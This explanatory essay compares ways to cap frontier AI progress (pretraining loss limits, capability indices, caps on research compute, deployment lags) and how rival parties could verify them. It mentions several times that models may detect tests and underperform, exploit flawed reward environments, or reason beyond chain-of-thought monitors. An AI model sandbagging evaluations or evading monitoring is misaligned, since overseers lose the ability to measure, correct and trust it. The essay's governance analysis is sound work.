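One token has moved the model from the bottom of Pachocki's window to well above it. An auditor checking the loss on each token would catch this immediately. Kaplan's examples are harder to condemn because developers might have honest reasons for them. They could change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a design that doesn't predict tokens one after another. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such changes needn't weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and that developers lose almost nothing by making them because no customer pays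 for a low loss.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim's post, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a developer cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial, but considered most other plausible measures easier to game. Both can be right, and the measure is probably good enough only for companies that let auditors see their training code.

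### Would a loss limit make training more dangerous?

Kaplan's third objection is that developers held to a fixed pretraining loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning riskier because a model learns whatever the scoring rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

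Anthropic also published automated audit scores for four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models with better bases behaved better, as Kaplan's argument predicts. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior.

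Pachocki has the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. They disagree about which stage of training does more to put a model beyond human oversight, and neither company has published enough to settle the question. A limit on loss alone could do harm if Kaplan is right, but if Pachocki is right, leaving loss out would remove the best early warning.

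### Gains that pile up behind a cap

A loss limit stops developers from training a better base model, but researchers could still learn how to train one by testing new methods in small runs while they waited. Lorica (2026) lists this among the problems with capping pretraining in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that someone has discovered but not yet used.

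Suppose the limit holds for two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When it ends, a developer with the same chips can train a model with nine times the effective compute it could have used at the start, and more if it bought chips during the limit. The developer could then recover much of the delayed progress in a single training run. New START created a similar problem by leaving stored warheads uncounted, but inspectors can at least count warheads. A training method may fit in a few pages, which a spy can copy. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the accumulated methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

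This objection applies to most ways of slowing AI. Larsen and colleagues note that moving computing power away from research leaves idle capacity that a company can move back, and that delaying the use of finished models leaves a stock of unused ability. They argue that such an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. In some cases nobody uses the stored progress all at once, because the limit lasts or the parties relax it gradually.

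Overall, they think a simple loss limit, under which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good but less good than other proposals. They would like it much more with restrictions on algorithmic research, which have the same enforcement problems as the restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty. They also think present base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably help build smarter systems despite the cap.

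Stein-Perlman is more negative. He thinks limits should apply to AI research as a whole, prefers caps on compute, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That last doubt bears directly on Pachocki's plan, because an outsider could not yet declare "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" finished. Manheim would first halt all training until there are agreed rules. Larsen and colleagues are more convincing on whether a loss limit is worth having, since clauses can be added to an incomplete standard. But if the milestone stays vague, the companies will be negotiating its meaning just when they most want to move past it.

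### How a capability index works

Kaplan wants developers to track a score for the finished model as well. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which governs how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the simplest version,

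expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

Take an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 12% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 190 | 98% |
| 210 | 99.8% |

In practice, software starts from the results of about 200 models on around 40 tests and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Not every model needs a result on every test, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

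The scale of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns in its *FAQ* that it may revisit these points as it adds models and tests. A treaty that set the limit at 180 would have to name the anchor models, the tests and the software version, or the limit could change without anyone agreeing to it.

Two versions of the same index can disagree widely. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Anthropic's internal version gives it 174.6. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method but added hundreds of tests, most of them private, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, and it runs its own models in their best internal configuration. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task a model can handle, measured by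 how long a person would need to do it. By that conversion, a ten-point gap corresponds to a roughly fourfold difference in time horizon.

A single number also hides differences between abilities. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the overall score would have stopped GPT-6 Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, the better model at software engineering. This is another reason to score each kind of danger separately.

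### Writing a score into a limit

**Tests become less useful as scores approach the maximum.** MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is typical. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, leaving little room for improvement. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Newer tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and fourteen retired ones.

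This problem is less serious for a fixed limit than for a series of rising limits such as Pachocki's. A test separates models best when its difficulty is close to their capability, so a limit at 180 needs tests with difficulties near 180. If later models get everything right on those tests, they are over the limit anyway. With rising limits, the parties have to agree on new, harder tests at each step.

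*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A limit requires only a ranking, since a model is either over the limit or not. But the people who set the limit need to know what a model at that score could do, and they can't learn that from the score.

**Test results can understate a model's capability.** A developer might weaken a model for the test, or the model might detect the test and underperform. Kaplan argues that a company has more to lose by faking a low capability score than by faking a high loss, because it must either sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This is a good argument for products, but it is weaker for models a company keeps to itself, which are now the most capable ones. By Anthropic's own figures, its best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, nearly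 7 points above its best released model. The company could use the full model for research and show testers a weaker version without losing sales.

A capability score also depends on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A limit set in such a score would have to specify the software around the model as well as the questions.

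**A capability score may come too late.** A developer that learns only after training that its model exceeds the limit can decline to release it, but its staff can still use the model and thieves can still steal the weights. Developers could test partly trained versions and stop early, though a final stretch of reinforcement learning might still add more capability than they expected. For this reason, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add the capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the company would check the results on unreleased models, an arrangement both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to.

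### The three units side by side

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the other side check it? | Roughly, from the number of chips and the hours they run | Only with the base model, a secret test text and the training code | Only with the finished model, secret tests and a fixed set-up |
| Does it track what the limit is for? | Less each year, as algorithms improve | It follows better pretraining but misses reinforcement learning and inference | It covers all three, but one average can hide a specific danger |
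| What does it lead developers to build? | Models that need fewer operations | Weaker bases with more reinforcement learning, or models with a misleadingly high loss | Models that do badly on the tests |
| When is the number available? | Before training | During and after pretraining | After training |

From left to right, the units get closer to what governments care about and harder for a rival to verify. Loss and capability scores suit an agreement between companies that accept auditors, which is the setting Pachocki and Kaplan have in mind. Under such a limit, two hostile governments would have to open their most valuable files to each other. An inspector would also have to confirm that the base model on the test machine was the one the developer built on. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing a few losses gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

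Companies that do accept auditors could use both measures and let either one trigger the limit. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a score limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the score limit, while GPT-4o and o1 would have stayed within both. The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 even though it was less capable than o1. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same kind of error in SALT II's type rule.

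## Could the limit apply to how computing power is used?

A limit could also restrict how much of a company's computing power goes into making better models. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies first publish how they use their chips, with an outside auditor checking the figures. The companies would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable.

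The proposal is part of a debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing, the most advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and a cap on research compute would at least give it a definite meaning.

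### From a log of jobs to a published share

The disclosure takes five steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, with the type of chip, the hours, and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also carry their code and data, and links to any AI agent that started them.
2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.
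4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 projects it did not count as capabilities research. It picks these at random, in proportion to the compute they used.
5. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the outcome with an invented company, before and after a cap of 20 percent:

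| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Counted as capabilities | 66% | 20% |

Under the counting rule in the second row, if a company trains on its answers to customers, or on paraphrases of them, the chip time that produced those answers counts as capabilities research.

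The "before" column may be close to how a real AI company divides its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in half a year, most of it on research and, by estimate, less than a third on serving customers. The estimate in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a single week. The invented company gives 4 ÷ (64 + 4), also about 6 percent, of its research compute to work outside capabilities.

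Anthropic volunteered the July estimate. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such figures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

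The random sample of projects could deter a good deal of mislabeling. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless research were really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects would belong to it is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader would still have to recognize the project for what it was.

### A year's delay and a 6 percent error

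Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up sharply. They call the estimate rough and say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

A simple check gives a similar figure. Going from 66 percent to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. But because the cap is a share, the allowance grows with the company's stock of chips. If the stock quadruples every year, research compute returns to its old level after

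log 4.4 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.1 years.

If the stock only doubles each year, this takes 2.1 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can handle. A cap on the share changes the level of research compute but not its growth after that. In such a model, the cap would delay progress by roughly the catch-up time without permanently slowing it. However, the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the things a cap is meant to delay.

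Dean and Larsen expect that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

Their figure of about 6 percent for the audit error assumes stricter checks than the five steps above, which they consider too weak once a cap gives companies a strong reason to cheat. Their main worries include research done on computers outside the log and research filed under another heading. If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's compute, a company that declares 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than its allowance. The same error would matter little for a company that declares 66 percent, so an audit that is accurate enough for disclosure may be too inaccurate for a tight cap.

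To deter false reports, developers would first make the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. As soon as possible, they would instead make it in financial filings, or under a law with real penalties.

### How many H100s is a chip worth?

The conversion ratio is an attributed number, like the ten warheads attributed to every SS-18 under START I, and a company can gain a lot from a favorable ratio.

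Suppose a Chinese company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 H20s, Nvidia's chip for China, to serve customers. The H20 does far less arithmetic per second than the H100, but its memory is slightly faster, which matters for inference.

| Basis for the ratio | One H20 counts as | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (total processing performance) | 0.15 H100s | 100,000 ÷ 115,000 = 87% |
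| Memory speed | 1.2 H100s | 100,000 ÷ 220,000 = 45% |

The company would prefer the second ratio. Both are defensible, so the parties would have to agree on one before anyone declared a share. They would also have to decide how to treat new chips that nobody has measured. They could avoid ratios by applying the cap to each type of chip separately. But then a company could no longer keep its best chips for research and its older ones for customers, which is often the efficient arrangement.

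The company's total compute matters just as much, because the cap is a fraction of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. It lists Google DeepMind as a separate developer. If Google could count every chip it owns, including those it rents out, 15 percent of the total would be a very generous allowance for DeepMind. A cap therefore needs to specify which chips count toward the total and how much compute each one represents.

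### Which work counts as "capabilities"?

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, begin with two requirements for a definition. Cutting the work it counts should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts.

Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower rule because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety. They also think outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They don't claim their categories identify which work really improves AI. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they regard activities that use very little compute as negligible.

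Two invented cases show how those principles work.

A company might use reinforcement learning to make its coding assistant fix bugs more reliably for paying customers. It could call this product development, and the definition excludes "narrow" product work. But the company's researchers also write code, so a better assistant would speed up their research. Wrongly excluding this training would be a worse mistake than wrongly counting it, so it should count. Adapting a model to one insurer's claim forms would be much easier to exclude.

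A safety team might train a large model with a new method to see whether it lies less often. If this takes 0.05 percent of the company's compute, there is no need to argue over whether it counts toward the limit. At 3 percent the question matters, because a method that makes a model more honest may also make it better at following instructions. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Under their rule, the experiment would count and use a fifth of a 15 percent allowance.

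Over-counting therefore most affects the safety research that most resembles ordinary training. It also weakens the incentive to avoid improving capabilities, because the team's work counts either way. SALT II's type rule had a similar effect on lightly loaded missiles. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exclusions for narrow safety and product work if they prove too hard to judge. That would simplify the audit but put even more safety research under the cap.

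### Why serving customers is free

Work for customers does not count toward the cap, however much of it a company does. Like the discount for bombers, the exemption is meant to steer the parties toward a less dangerous use of what they have. It also lets companies keep earning money under the cap.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the cap frees 46 percent of the company's compute, and 32 of those 46 points go to customers. The economist Gan (2026) gives a reason to question that split in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety does not change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capabilities research delays them.

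In one version of the model, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same change lowers it to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. They depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows, but they suggest that customers shouldn't automatically get most of the compute a cap frees.

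The exemption is also easier to abuse than the bomber discount was, because a chip can switch from serving customers to running experiments within a day. Customers can do AI research as well. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) notes that auditors would have to check that a company wasn't getting research back from its own customer-facing models, or buying it from a competitor's. The rule on training with customer results covers only one way exempt compute can improve the next model.

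### Making researchers use older models

Another option is to limit which models developers can use for AI research, instead of limiting compute. Under a deployment lag, a developer can train and sell new models, but can use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research. Under a freeze, it can't use any model above a set level of capability for that research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a trial in which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

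A 14-day lag delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the older model. If the new model makes research s times as fast, the time lost is

lag × (1 − 1/s).

| How much the new model speeds up research | Lost with a 14-day lag | Lost with a 90-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9.3 days | 60 days |

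Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The waits would total 84 days, but at a speed-up of 1.5 times per generation, the real delay would be about 28 days. Amodei presents the trial as a small first step and an experiment, which is fair given how short the delay would be.

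In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the most direct comparison of the two policies, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They think the choice is close enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits. Both have worked on the cap proposals, so their mild preference for caps is unsurprising. The table above fits their view, since a lag has little effect while each new model helps research only modestly, and a much larger effect once models do most of the research.

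Much depends on whether AI labor or computing power is driving progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, discusses an estimate by METR that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add. One version of the underlying model is

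rate of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

A cap that cuts experiments by a factor of 4.4 slows progress by a factor of about 1.9 (4.4^0.45). If AI agents running on the same chips do all the labor, and their number falls in proportion, progress slows by a factor of 4.4. Giving up a new model that doubles the value of research labor slows progress by a factor of about 1.5 (2^0.55), and only until the lag ends.

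In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pretraining used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that caps on compute alone would do much to slow such discoveries. A large company held to 15 percent could still run almost any single experiment, although fewer at once.

A lag still requires an audit. Lifland points out that someone has to check that none of the company's internal jobs use a restricted model and that no chips are missing from the records. Anthropic's version restricts only research that improves capabilities, so it also needs a definition of that research, like the one Westover and Sheffield are trying to write.

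### What could rival governments check?

The discussion so far assumes a company that lets auditors in, but that may not be enough. The AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Even without an agreement, Lifland and colleagues note, an American cap would slow China somewhat because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

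An equal percentage would be hard to sell in Beijing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. If China has 100 units and both countries cap research at 15 percent, then

United States: 900 × 0.15 = 135 units

China: 100 × 0.15 = 15 units.

The United States could then do more AI research than China, even if China used all of its AI chips for research. China would presumably ask for equal totals, like those the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted for missiles, and the United States would presumably refuse.

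A national limit would also have to cover many more chips than company disclosures do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half.

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware measures and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The crudest measures already exist. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal a large data center. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly a thousand times as much. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and no published study measures how often they would raise a false alarm.

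Software that classifies jobs by their power use, network traffic and chip activity does better. It identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even perfect accuracy would not establish whether a company had complied with a cap on use, because an AI agent fixing code for a customer and one fixing code for the company's next model may run the same model on the same chips, and the hardware activity would look much the same.

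Meters built into chips could count operations more reliably. One design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, taking up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. H100s already have operation counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A full system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime, which would make such a system harder to impose. He doesn't expect any hardware to be tamper-proof, so he would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do.

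The methods also differ in how much they give away:

| Method | What it can establish | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power and infrared monitoring | That a large site exists and roughly how hard it is working | Little that satellites don't already show |
| Inspection of a data center | How many chips it holds, and of what type | Network layout, suppliers and physical security |
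| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Who the customers are and how fast they are growing |
| Meters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | When large training runs start and stop |
| Job logs | What the computation was for | Code, training data and research plans |

Enforcing a cap on use requires knowing what computing power was used for, and only the job logs show that. They are also the records a company would least want a rival to read. Under New START, hosts put covers over their warheads, but no one has an equally simple way to hide the sensitive parts of a log, because an inspector who can't read a job's code has to trust someone else's label for it.

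Rival governments could read fewer records if they declared some data centers for research and others for customers, physically separating the two uses as START I did with conventional and nuclear bombers. Every chip at a research site would count in full, even when idle, as an empty launcher did under START I. Any chip that inspectors found at an undeclared site would also count in full. Inspectors would then need detailed records only from the customer sites, which hold fewer research secrets but a great deal of private data. This arrangement would be less efficient, because a company could no longer use spare customer chips for research at night.
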